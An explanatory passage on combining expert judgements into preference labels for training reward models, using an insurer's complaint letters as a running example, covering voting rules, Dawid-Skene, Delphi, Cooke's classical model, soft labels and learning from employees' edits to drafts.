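Much of the disagreement in preference data seems to be about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined pairs of replies from two datasets on which labellers had clearly disagreed. It attributed the disagreement to length in 38% of pairs from one dataset and 44% from the other, to vague prompts in 20% and 22%, and to errors in the replies in 14% and 24%. A pair could have several causes, which the researchers inferred from the texts, so the shares are informed guesses about what the labellers were thinking. An insurer could remove much of the disagreement about length by stating in its guideline how long a letter should be.

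Sometimes the rating scale itself causes disagreement. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of answers to clinical questions, merged "partially agree" with "agree" because the distinction added variability but no value.

Missing context and ambiguity are harder to tell apart, because both make labellers hesitate. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, gave trainee linguists separate "Ambiguous" and "Uncertain" labels, the first for sentences that fit more than one category. The insurer could use similar labels to separate letters that need a ruling from those that need the claim file. A handler would mark "we will put this right" as ambiguous if it could refer to either the kitchen or the missed calls, and as uncertain if she didn't know whether the assessor had already visited.

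Even thorough training does not guarantee close agreement. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which raters of counselling sessions had about 40 hours of training and still reached only fair agreement on some qualities. The psychiatrists' short training, at 90 minutes, was therefore probably not the only obstacle to agreement.

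Differences in philosophy are easier to settle inside an organisation than across a profession, because the organisation can set a rule. If a company wants its mental health chatbot to state in every answer that it is an AI, its experts can label by that rule even if they dislike it. But a rule can't settle whether the disclaimer helps users, so the company still has to take the experts' disagreement on that question seriously.

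### When everyone is wrong together

High agreement shows that labels are reliable, meaning other labellers with the same training would probably give similar ones. It doesn't show that they are valid, meaning they measure what they should. James points out that biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, as can tight deadlines, which encourage superficial judgements. A habit that all the handlers share, such as marking down letters that mention the ombudsman, could also give a kappa of 1.

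Two studies of model judges show how this can happen. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two language models that judged literature reviews agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those on which they matched experts poorly. The researchers suspect that both models rewarded polish over substance. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and one clinician agreed on 47 of 50 items, with a kappa of 0.88, but that clinician and a second one reached a kappa of only 0.47. If only the first pair had been compared, the labels would have seemed almost indisputable.

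To test validity, the insurer needs evidence from outside the group that agreed. An outside lawyer can supply it on legal points. The manager defines a promise by what a customer would expect, so the insurer can test for promises directly by showing some approved letters to policyholders and asking what they expect to happen next. If many expect a new kitchen, the letters contain a promise, even if the handlers agree that they don't.

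## How expert judgements are combined

Even with a clear guideline, the insurer's three handlers will sometimes label the same letter differently. A preference pair can have only one chosen reply, so the insurer must either reduce the three labels to one or find a way to train on all of them.

### Majority voting

The simplest rule is to take whichever label most handlers gave. Suppose each handler is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

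0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three handlers each independently pick the right letter 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five such handlers, this rises to 94.2%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. For example, if crowdworkers who don't know about the ban on promises pick the right letter 40% of the time, a majority of three will pick it only 35.2% of the time.

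The gain depends on independence. If the handlers all learned the job from the same colleague and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, exactly like each handler alone. For cases in between, a formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / ( 1 + (k − 1)φ )

where k is the number of labellers and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate, taking the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

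People did better in the same study, where ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But those labels came from a large pool of strangers, and handlers who share an office probably make more of the same mistakes. The insurer may therefore gain more from adding a lawyer, who makes different mistakes, than from adding a fourth handler.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

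A majority vote gives a trainee as much say as a handler with twenty years' experience. If the insurer knows how accurate each labeller is, it can combine their judgements more accurately than a majority vote does.

Suppose again that labellers err independently, and that before anyone votes either letter is equally likely to be the better one. A labeller with accuracy p who chooses letter B is p / (1 − p) times as likely to do so when B really is better as when it isn't. Her vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B by that number, and a vote for A divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

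log odds that B is better = sum of wᵢ over votes for B − sum of wᵢ over votes for A, with wᵢ = log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) )

The insurer should choose B when the total is positive. A labeller who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because her vote is evidence for the other letter. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes under these assumptions, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts.

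For example, three labellers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would have weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the most accurate one chooses B and the others choose A, the odds in favour of B are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so there is an 80% probability that B is better. The two weaker labellers can never outvote her, so the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% under an unweighted majority. Their choices still affect how far the insurer can trust the result. When both agree with her, the probability that it is right rises to 95%.

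Weaker labellers become more useful when the strong ones disagree. The figures in an example from *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) fit a panel of two people with an accuracy of 0.9 and three with an accuracy of 0.6. Either strong member alone is right 90% of the time, while an unweighted majority vote is right 87.7% and a weighted vote is right 92.7%.

The insurer has to estimate the accuracies, and estimates from small tests can be misleading. A handler who gets ten out of ten test letters right has an observed accuracy of 100%, which gives her an infinite weight, so she would always overrule everyone else. If the insurer instead starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then updates on her test results, her weight is log 11, or about 2.4.

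### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Testing labellers requires letters with known answers, but in 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that works without them. It estimates the labellers' accuracies and the true answers together, on the basis that a labeller who usually agrees with accurate colleagues is probably accurate too.

Suppose the handlers mark each letter as containing a promise or not. Let π(k) be the share of letters whose true category is k, and let θₘ(j | k) be the probability that handler m answers j when the truth is k. With formulas like those in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the procedure runs as follows:

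1. Give each letter a provisional probability of containing a promise, such as the share of handlers who said it did.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and estimate each handler's habits. θₘ(j | k) is the total probability of category k among the letters that m labelled j, divided by the total probability of k among all the letters m labelled. π(k) is the average probability of k.
3. Recalculate each letter's probabilities from those habits. The probability of category k is proportional to π(k) multiplied by θₘ(m's label | k) for every handler m.
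4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method estimates that 20% of letters contain a promise, that a careful handler flags 90% of the letters with a promise and 1% of those without, and that two hurried colleagues each flag 50% and 10%. If only the careful handler flags a letter, the calculation for "promise" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045, and for "no promise" it is 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0065. Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives an 87% probability that the letter contains a promise, although the majority didn't flag it. If only the two hurried colleagues flag a letter, the probability is 39%, so the result again differs from the majority's judgement.

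With only two labellers, the method can't estimate how accurate each one is. Suppose a labeller's accuracy, p, is the same on both kinds of letter, and let s = 2p − 1, so that s is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Two independent labellers then agree with probability (1 + s₁s₂) / 2. If they agree on 70% of letters, s₁s₂ is 0.4, which fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.75, in either order, or one perfect labeller and one at 0.7. Labelling more letters would give a more precise estimate of the agreement rate but wouldn't show which accuracies are correct.

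A third labeller supplies two more agreement rates, giving three equations for three unknowns. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves that this is enough if at least three labellers do not just guess and the labellers are better than chance on average. Without the last condition, the data would fit equally well if everybody were usually wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that two labellers can be enough if the items fall into two groups with different shares of positive cases. The insurer might use letters from before and after the ban as the two groups, as long as the handlers make the same kinds of mistakes on both.

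Preference labels can be ambiguous in a similar way. In an example from *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), someone chooses one model's answers over another's 60% of the time. Either this person judges every pair carefully and the model is better 60% of the time, or the model is always better and the person judges only a fifth of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. It's impossible to tell which from the labels alone, so Cai and Li add prior knowledge about how much the two models are likely to differ in quality.

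Estimates from the minimum of three labellers are also fragile. Two handlers who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of letters. In a batch of 50, the observed agreement rate will typically be off by about seven percentage points, so s₁s₂ could easily come out as 0.02 or 0.30 instead of 0.16, and the accuracies calculated from it would be very unreliable.

Shared errors cause even more trouble, and a larger batch doesn't help. If two handlers wrongly mark down letters that mention the ombudsman and a lawyer doesn't, their agreement makes them look accurate and the lawyer inaccurate. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) warns that both weighted voting and Dawid-Skene can count such agreement more than once. On the sentence pairs in Kohli's study, Dawid-Skene was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

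The results that favour Dawid-Skene come largely from simulations. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), it beat majority voting by six to seven points with three to seven votes per item. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), Dawid-Skene held up when as many as 40% of labellers were adversarial, while majority voting got much worse. However, the simulated labellers in the retail study voted independently, as Dawid-Skene assumes. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simple majority voting did better with 10 to 20 fairly good labellers.

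Dawid-Skene therefore seems best suited to a crowd of strangers with very different levels of care. It also assumes that every item belongs to a definite category, and *AGORA* (2026) points out that this is the wrong model when quality is a matter of degree. An insurer with three handlers would do better to test them on letters its manager has already judged.

### Discussion, Delphi and adjudication

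Every voting rule discards the labellers' reasons. Suppose one handler notices that a letter gives the ombudsman's deadline without saying when the six months begin. Her two colleagues, who missed this, will outvote her. If the three discuss the letter, she can point to the sentence and they will probably change their minds.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect in an early project on detecting diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists graded photographs alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. Individually, they caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the consensus grade counted as moderate or worse. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, and they agreed on the remaining 11.9% only after discussion. The comparison is partly circular because it treats the consensus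 grade as correct.

The specialists disagreed because specks of dust on the lens looked like lesions and the official definitions left the boundaries between grades unclear. Once they had agreed on more precise definitions, many of the disagreements disappeared. Krause and colleagues didn't need adjudicated labels for all their data. They trained on more than 1.6 million images with cheaper labels and used 3,737 adjudicated ones to choose the model's settings.

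*Individuals vs. BARD*, an experiment on group reasoning, lists anchoring on the first opinion, groupthink and social pressure as hazards of discussion. The Delphi method is designed to let people exchange reasons without the social pressure. Helmer, Dalkey and Gordon developed it at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, according to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. Participants answer separately and anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and each person may then revise their answer. After a few rounds, the coordinator combines the final answers.

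In the insurer's case, the coordinator might report that two people passed the letter and one failed it because it didn't say when the deadline started running. The coordinator wouldn't reveal whether the lawyer or the trainee had objected. With only three handlers, the others would probably guess, so Delphi makes more sense for a larger panel spread over several offices.

*Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* notes that health researchers often use Delphi to find consensus, but that recommendations from an American health agency place it at the lowest level of evidence for claims about causes. The ranking compares Delphi with clinical trials rather than with other ways of combining opinions.

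Adjudication takes less time because a senior colleague decides only the items on which two labellers disagree. If there are only two possible answers, it gives the same result as a majority vote of all three, as long as the senior would have judged the same way alone. Suppose the two handlers are each right 80% of the time and the senior 90%, all independently. The handlers agree on the right answer for 64% of letters and disagree on 32%, and the senior gets 90% of those right. Overall accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 92.8%, which is better than the senior alone, and she reads fewer than a third of the letters. However, she never sees the 4% that both handlers get wrong, and that share grows if they tend to make the same mistakes.

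Projects differ in how soon they bring in a senior expert. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two specialists could grade a disputed image up to three times before a senior specialist graded it independently. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, used three-way votes in one stage and sent only the 4.2% of items without a majority to its senior researcher.

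More recent evidence suggests that majority votes and adjudicators are both less reliable than Krause and colleagues' results might imply. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They then had a language model search for errors too, and sent 834 passages, nearly all disputed, to medical experts. In about 70% of the comparisons between an original label and an expert's, the expert saw an error where the original labeller had seen none. Adding more votes would not have helped if the new voters overlooked the same subtle errors.

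When two medical experts adjudicated the same passage, they reached the same verdict only 81% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05, although it is bound to be low when nearly all the verdicts are "error". The experts also read comments pointing out possible errors before they gave their final answer, which may have encouraged them to find some. Cecil and Freedman advise against treating one adjudicator's verdict as definitive. An insurer could have a second senior repeat a sample of the adjudications to see how much the verdicts depend on the adjudicator.

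### Performance weighting with test questions

The classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991, weights experts' numerical estimates by how well the experts do on test questions, including how well they judge their own uncertainty. It is usually applied to questions with little data, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

The insurer might ask its experts what percentage of policyholders will expect payment after reading a letter. Each expert gives three figures: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of being below, a middle one that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of being above. The experts also answer test questions, which Cooke calls seed questions, about letters for which the insurer already has survey results.

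For 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value below her low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above. The model compares the shares actually observed, s₁ to s₄, with the expected shares p₁ to p₄ (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05):

T = 2N × ( s₁ log(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ log(s₄/p₄) )

N is the number of seed questions. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The information score I is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could always be right by answering "between 0% and 100%", which would be no use to the insurer. The expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The model then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

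The calibration score falls sharply as an expert's calibration worsens. An expert whose 20 true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the four ranges scores 1. One with 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, and an overconfident one with 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001. A few people can therefore get nearly all the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated how likely patients were to die within 30 days. After 14 test questions, two surgical residents held 93% of the weight. The residents may have been the best judges of their own uncertainty, since seniority doesn't guarantee that skill, but 14 questions are weak evidence for ignoring almost everyone else.

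*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but notes that those comparisons used the scoring formula from Cooke's model, on the same questions that had set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights on some seed questions and scores them on others. Eggstaff and colleagues did this in 2014, and Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* presents the results for 62 studies as clear support for performance weighting.

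Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, separate two sources of improvement over an equal-weight combination of the experts' middle figures. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the middle gave a 46% improvement, and adding performance weights raised it to 65%. Most of the gain thus came from asking experts for ranges, which requires no test questions. Cooke has an obvious interest in the result, though it doesn't especially favour his weights.

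Critics mostly object to the seed questions used to test experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argue that ten seed questions can't show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, adds that seed questions are often related. If the insurer surveyed all its policyholders just after a scandal, their distrust would shift every answer the same way, and a good expert could appear badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

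For yes-or-no labels, the insurer can use a simpler version of the same idea by testing its handlers on past rulings and turning their accuracies into log-odds weights. The weights can start nearly equal and diverge only as results accumulate. The advantage over equal weights will be greatest if some labellers are very poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found this when it applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models. Those weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not the best on every measure, and their advantage was clearest after unreliable models had joined the panel.

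### Training on the disagreement

All these methods end with one answer. The insurer can also keep the split and train on it.

The easiest way is to use soft labels, which record the share of labellers who preferred each letter. If a share q chose B, the loss for the reward model becomes

loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

where d is B's reward minus A's. It is lowest when σ(d) = q. If two of three handlers chose B, training therefore aims for a lead of 0.69 points, whereas a majority label would keep pushing the lead upwards. Entering each handler's vote as a separate preference pair has the same effect. A panel of three gives only a rough idea of q, however. On a question that divides handlers 60 to 40, three of them will still be unanimous 28% of the time.

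Soft labels record how many people disagreed but not who they were. A labeller-specific reward model keeps that information, typically by using a shared network with a separate output for each person. It could estimate what the lawyer would say about a letter she has never read. In "jury learning", a 2022 method that Coyne discusses, a developer models every labeller and then chooses which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions. But each person has to label enough letters for the model to learn their habits.

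The insurer could also train several reward models, perhaps one on the lawyers' labels and one on the handlers', and combine their scores. If it averages them, a high score from the handlers' model can offset a low one from the lawyers' model. Using the lower of the two scores prevents this. Either way, the insurer must first put both models on a common scale, because only differences between rewards from the same model are meaningful. Coyne also mentions a 2024 method that prioritises the groups whose preferences the model has so far fitted worst.

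Keeping disagreement doesn't automatically make a model more accurate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three ways of training a classifier to separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones: majority labels, soft labels and separate outputs for each labeller. None recovered accuracy on posts near the boundary. Only calibration improved, meaning that the model's stated confidence better matched the real uncertainty. Labellers who disagreed often highlighted the same words, so they apparently saw the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

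That experiment involved a classifier, not a reward model or a model that writes letters, so it applies to the insurer only by analogy. Accuracy is also an awkward measure for boundary cases, because it assumes there is one right answer. Better calibration could still be useful. If the reward model gives two drafts nearly equal scores because the experts were split, the insurer can send the case to a person instead of posting the draft with the slightly higher score.

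### Why preferences are harder to pool than facts

Voting can settle a factual question because each vote is evidence about the correct answer, and enough independent votes reveal it. Preferences may have no correct answer to recover, in which case majority votes can contradict one another. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes voting rules designed to recover a true label from soft labels, which it describes as more natural when disagreement is legitimate.

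Suppose a lawyer, a complaints handler and a customer service manager rank three acceptable letters. One is full of legal detail, one is warm and one is short.

| Expert | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Detailed | Warm | Short |
| Complaints handler | Warm | Short | Detailed |
| Customer service manager | Short | Detailed | Warm |

The lawyer and the manager prefer the detailed letter to the warm one. The lawyer and the handler prefer the warm letter to the short one. The handler and the manager prefer the short letter to the detailed one. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle, even though each expert's own ranking is consistent.

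No reward model can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to score the detailed letter above the warm one, the warm one above the short one, and the short one above the detailed one. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all three comparisons fits best when it gives the letters equal scores, as though the experts were indifferent. Whoever chooses which pairs to label can also determine the ranking without realising it. If the insurer collects only the detailed–warm and warm–short pairs, the model will rank the detailed letter above the short one, even though two of the three experts prefer the short one.

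Cycles may be uncommon. If three people ranked three letters at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a cycle, and colleagues with similar views should produce fewer. Even without a cycle, methods that estimate accuracy go wrong when they treat a difference in taste as an error. Dawid-Skene would give a low weight to a lawyer who consistently wants more detail than her colleagues, even though the right amount of detail is a matter of taste.

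### A ruling or a range of views

An organisation can get around this problem by making a rule. Once a manager has ruled that letters should put legal detail before brevity, and the guideline includes the ruling, there is a right answer. Labellers can be accurate or inaccurate about the insurer's ruling even if they couldn't be about which letter is best, so test questions, weighted votes and Dawid-Skene make sense again.

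The case for a ruling is strong. The insurer has to send one letter, and two customers with the same burst pipe should not be treated differently because the training labels conflicted. A regulator can ask the manager to justify a ruling, whereas nobody in particular is responsible for an average. Coyne recommends a single label when labellers are meant to reproduce the organisation's own judgement, because their disagreement can then be treated as noise. A ruling also avoids the problem Jafari and colleagues raised about their psychiatrists, that an average can represent a standard nobody holds.

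However, a ruling can be wrong about customers. If the manager decides that customers like detail and 60% of them don't, consistent labels will only make the model more reliable at giving those customers detail they don't want. A dissenting expert may also have noticed something the manager missed. Jafari and colleagues want developers to preserve experts' disagreement and learn from it, since it can reflect real clinical knowledge. Customers also differ, and a bereaved customer may need the warm letter while a landlord with twelve properties wants the short one. A single rule would hide this difference, which the split labels could have revealed.

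A ruling seems better for most of the insurer's own rules, provided it is based on the experts' reasons and not just a count of their votes. The exceptions are questions about how customers react, where the proportions matter, and questions the company has authorised a representative panel to decide.

Keeping the original votes makes a ruling easier to reverse. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of political comments in Bangladesh, recorded the two initial labels, the labellers' confidence and the senior validator's decision for every disputed item. If an insurer keeps a similar record and its manager later changes her mind about legal detail, it can find the affected pairs and relabel them without asking its experts to start again.

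## Employees' edits to model drafts

All the methods so far take people away from their work to label letters. But if the insurer's handlers already use the model to draft letters, they produce a comparison whenever they correct a draft before sending it. Software can store the prompt (the complaint and the claim file), the model's draft and the letter the handler sent.

Suppose an insurer's model drafts "Dear Mrs Hall, we will pay for your kitchen. The assessor will visit on Tuesday." The claims handler sends "Hello Mrs Hall, the assessor will visit on Thursday." Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that a preference for the edited text over the draft is reliable by construction, because the editor wrote the second text to improve on the first. But the handler and the insurer may disagree about what counts as an improvement. Here the handler removed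 a promise the insurer forbids, corrected the day of the visit and changed the greeting, and the stored record doesn't include her reasons for any of these edits.

### Three uses for the same edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train on these records. Below, x is the prompt, y is the draft, y′ is the version sent, π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the frozen model that wrote the drafts.

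The simplest is to imitate the edited text, which is supervised fine-tuning. Training maximises

average of log π(y′ | x)

An unedited draft counts as a good letter here.

Another option is to use ordinary DPO, with the edited text y′ as the chosen reply and the draft y as the rejected one. Unedited drafts then provide no training signal, because the two texts are identical.

The last is to treat the size of the edit as a cost, c. Misra and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of words that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the sent version, divided by the length of the draft. The handler replaced two words and deleted six in a draft of 15, so c = 8/15 = 0.53. A cost model f learns to predict this number from the prompt and the draft by minimising the average of ( f(x, y) − c )². The language model then writes its own letters, and training minimises

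average of f̄(x, y) + β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

As before, β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. f̄ is a cautious version of f that gives each letter the highest cost predicted by any of the cost functions that fit the records about equally well. This discourages the model from moving towards letters whose cost is unknown. f̄ is generally impractical to calculate, so it is mainly useful for the theory.

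Edit distance measures how much an employee changes a draft, which is a poor guide to how bad the draft was. Removing the promise changed six words, while making a paragraph friendlier might change 40, so a model trained to reduce edit distance would probably learn the friendly tone first. The theory works with any measure of distance, though, so the insurer could count a deleted promise as 50 words.

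### What the theory assumes about editors

Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user who gets draft y sends y′. Let π★ be the best model, meaning the one with the lowest expected edit cost plus the usual penalty for moving away from π₀. Misra and colleagues assume that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π★(y′ | x) / π★(y | x)

The paper assumes that if the best model is nine times as likely to write letter B as letter A, users given A turn it into B nine times as often as users given B turn it into A. Users may therefore make a letter worse, but less often than they make it better. The paper also assumes that, whatever the draft, a user has at least some probability γ of producing the best letter in a single edit.

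This leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. A record with letters y and y′ can arise in two ways: the model drafted y and the user changed it to y′, or the reverse. Leaving out x, the probability that y′ is the version the user sent is

P(y′ preferred to y) = π₀(y) q(y′ | y) / [ π₀(y) q(y′ | y) + π₀(y′) q(y | y′) ]

By the assumption, π★(y′) and π★(y) can take the place of the two q terms, since they have the same ratio. The best model also has the form familiar from DPO, π★(y) = π₀(y) · exp( −c(y) / β ) / Z, where c(y) is the expected edit cost of y. After substitution, π₀ and Z cancel, leaving

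P(y′ preferred to y) = σ( ( c(y) − c(y′) ) / β )

So a low edit cost plays the role of a high reward, which justifies using DPO even though a person wrote one of the two letters. (The paper's own last line omits the division by β, which changes the strength of the preference but not its direction.)

In this theory, the best letter is one that users leave unchanged. Training on edits can therefore teach a model what the insurer's employees will accept, but this matches the insurer's standard only if employees apply that standard when they edit. If handlers routinely leave "we will put this right" in letters, the model judged best will write it, even if it doesn't meet the insurer's standard.

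The paper proves different guarantees for the three uses:

- Imitation has an error that no amount of data removes. Its bound grows with (1 − γ) · D, where D is the distance between the original model's output and the best model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.2 and D is 0.5, the edited letters can still be 0.4 away from the best ones, and a perfect imitator will be too.
- Preference training has no such floor, because a pair only has to point in the right direction. It needs more records if the existing drafts and edits give poor coverage of the letters that the trained model might write.
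- Cost training doesn't need the assumption about how users edit. It does need an original model that already writes the best letters fairly often, and costs that are simple enough to predict.

Imitation therefore suits thorough editors, while preference training copes better with people who fix one thing and move on.

### Letting edit costs choose the model

An organisation seldom knows beforehand which of these conditions it meets. Misra and colleagues suggest training several models in different ways, including one on a weighted sum of the imitation and preference objectives, and choosing among them in daily use. After trying each model once, the system gives letter number t to the model with the lowest value of

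C / N − α √( log t / N )

C is the model's total edit cost so far, N is the number of letters it has drafted, and α sets how much the system experiments. Suppose one model has drafted 60 letters at an average edit cost of 0.30 and another has drafted ten at 0.40. With α = 0.5, their scores for the next letter are 0.17 and 0.07. The second model gets the letter because its score is lower. Its average is worse, but ten letters are too few to rule it out. As evidence accumulates, the model with the lower average edit cost drafts most of the letters.

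This takes a few hundred letters, far fewer than training would. However, weaker models draft some of them. If one model is always best, using it from the start would avoid those weaker drafts.

A language model, Qwen3-32B, edited the drafts in place of human users, in a setup adapted from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). It edited to a list of preferences for each type of source article, such as a question-and-answer format, and the list was hidden from the drafting model, Llama 3.1 8B. A simulated "strong" user edited for every preference on the list and a "weak" user for a random selection. Each kind of user supplied 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for training. In the tests, a strong user edited 200 new drafts, and the researchers ran everything three times. The table gives the average edit cost, where lower is better, and each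 method's largest gap to the best method in any column.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

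Imitation barely helped with summaries when the training edits came from a weak user, as the theory predicts. DPO did better there, but with a strong user's summaries it did worse than no training. Choosing among models was not the best method in any column. Its largest gap was 0.159, effectively tied with 0.161 for the combined objective. The results support combining imitation with preferences much more clearly than choosing among models afterwards. Misra and colleagues didn't train a model on cost, because the method is hard to implement. The simulated users also had fixed lists of preferences, so their edits didn't reflect time pressure or new information from outside the draft.

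### Training on real employees' edits

Some of the best evidence on edits as preference data comes from professional translators, who have corrected machine drafts for years. The software company SAP's dictionary lists 27 German translations of the English word "transfer", and the right one depends on context and house style. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025), Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues collected 123,518 translations in which an editor had replaced one dictionary term with another. Their 7-billion-parameter model initially chose the editor's term 36.1% of the time. Training the model to imitate the edited translations raised this to 53.7%, and adding preference training with extra weight on the corrected terms raised it to 56.3%.

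GPT-4.1 scored 43.5% without the dictionary and 37.1% with it, even though it used a permitted term 98.2% of the time when it had the dictionary. The edits evidently contained information about which term fits where that the dictionary lacked. Editors also differ in the terms they choose, so some of the remaining errors reflect disagreement between people.

The 2024 translation experiments by Berger and colleagues show why imitation should usually come before preference training. On English-Russian texts, preference training alone scored 72.9 on an automatic quality measure, imitation alone scored 93.6, and imitation followed by preference training scored 94.8. Preference training changes the relative probability of two texts, but a model that would hardly ever write either of them may still not write them after training.

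Airbnb has tried something closer to the insurer's situation. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a model that takes notes on customer cases while support staff correct them. Each corrected note goes into the prompt for the next one, so the correction takes effect immediately. For later training, a language model checks the edited notes, people review a sample, and a stronger model rewrites those that fail. The company keeps only pairs that show a clear improvement. Training on 8,000 examples raised completeness from 0.824 to 0.842 and the overall score from 0.879 to 0.885, though some of this small gain may come from the stronger model's rewriting. Airbnb still had good reason not to trust every edit, because human reviewers scored the English notes its staff wrote themselves 0.683 for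 completeness, compared with 0.884 for the model's.

### Separating the reasons for an edit

The three changes to Mrs Hall's letter need different treatment.

| Change | Likely reason | How to check | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of payment deleted | The insurer's standard | A rule covers it, and other handlers make the same deletion | Keep |
| "Tuesday" becomes "Thursday" | A fact | Look in the claim file that the model saw | Keep if the file said Thursday, otherwise undo it or add the new date to the prompt |
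| "Dear" becomes "Hello" | Personal taste | No rule covers it, and other handlers leave "Dear" alone | Undo |

If the file said Tuesday and the assessor rang that morning to change the visit, the model could not have known. Training on many such edits would teach it to write dates that it has no evidence for. The chosen letter should therefore keep the draft's date, which matches the file even though the visit has moved. Restoring the draft's date and greeting gives "Dear Mrs Hall, the assessor will visit on Tuesday", which differs from the draft only in the promise.

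Employees often edit drafts using facts the model didn't have. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical appointments and estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input didn't support. They had GPT-5.5 split the edits into the smallest changes that each had a single purpose, then label each change as clinical or not, supported by the input or not, and general or personal. Software then undid the unwanted changes.

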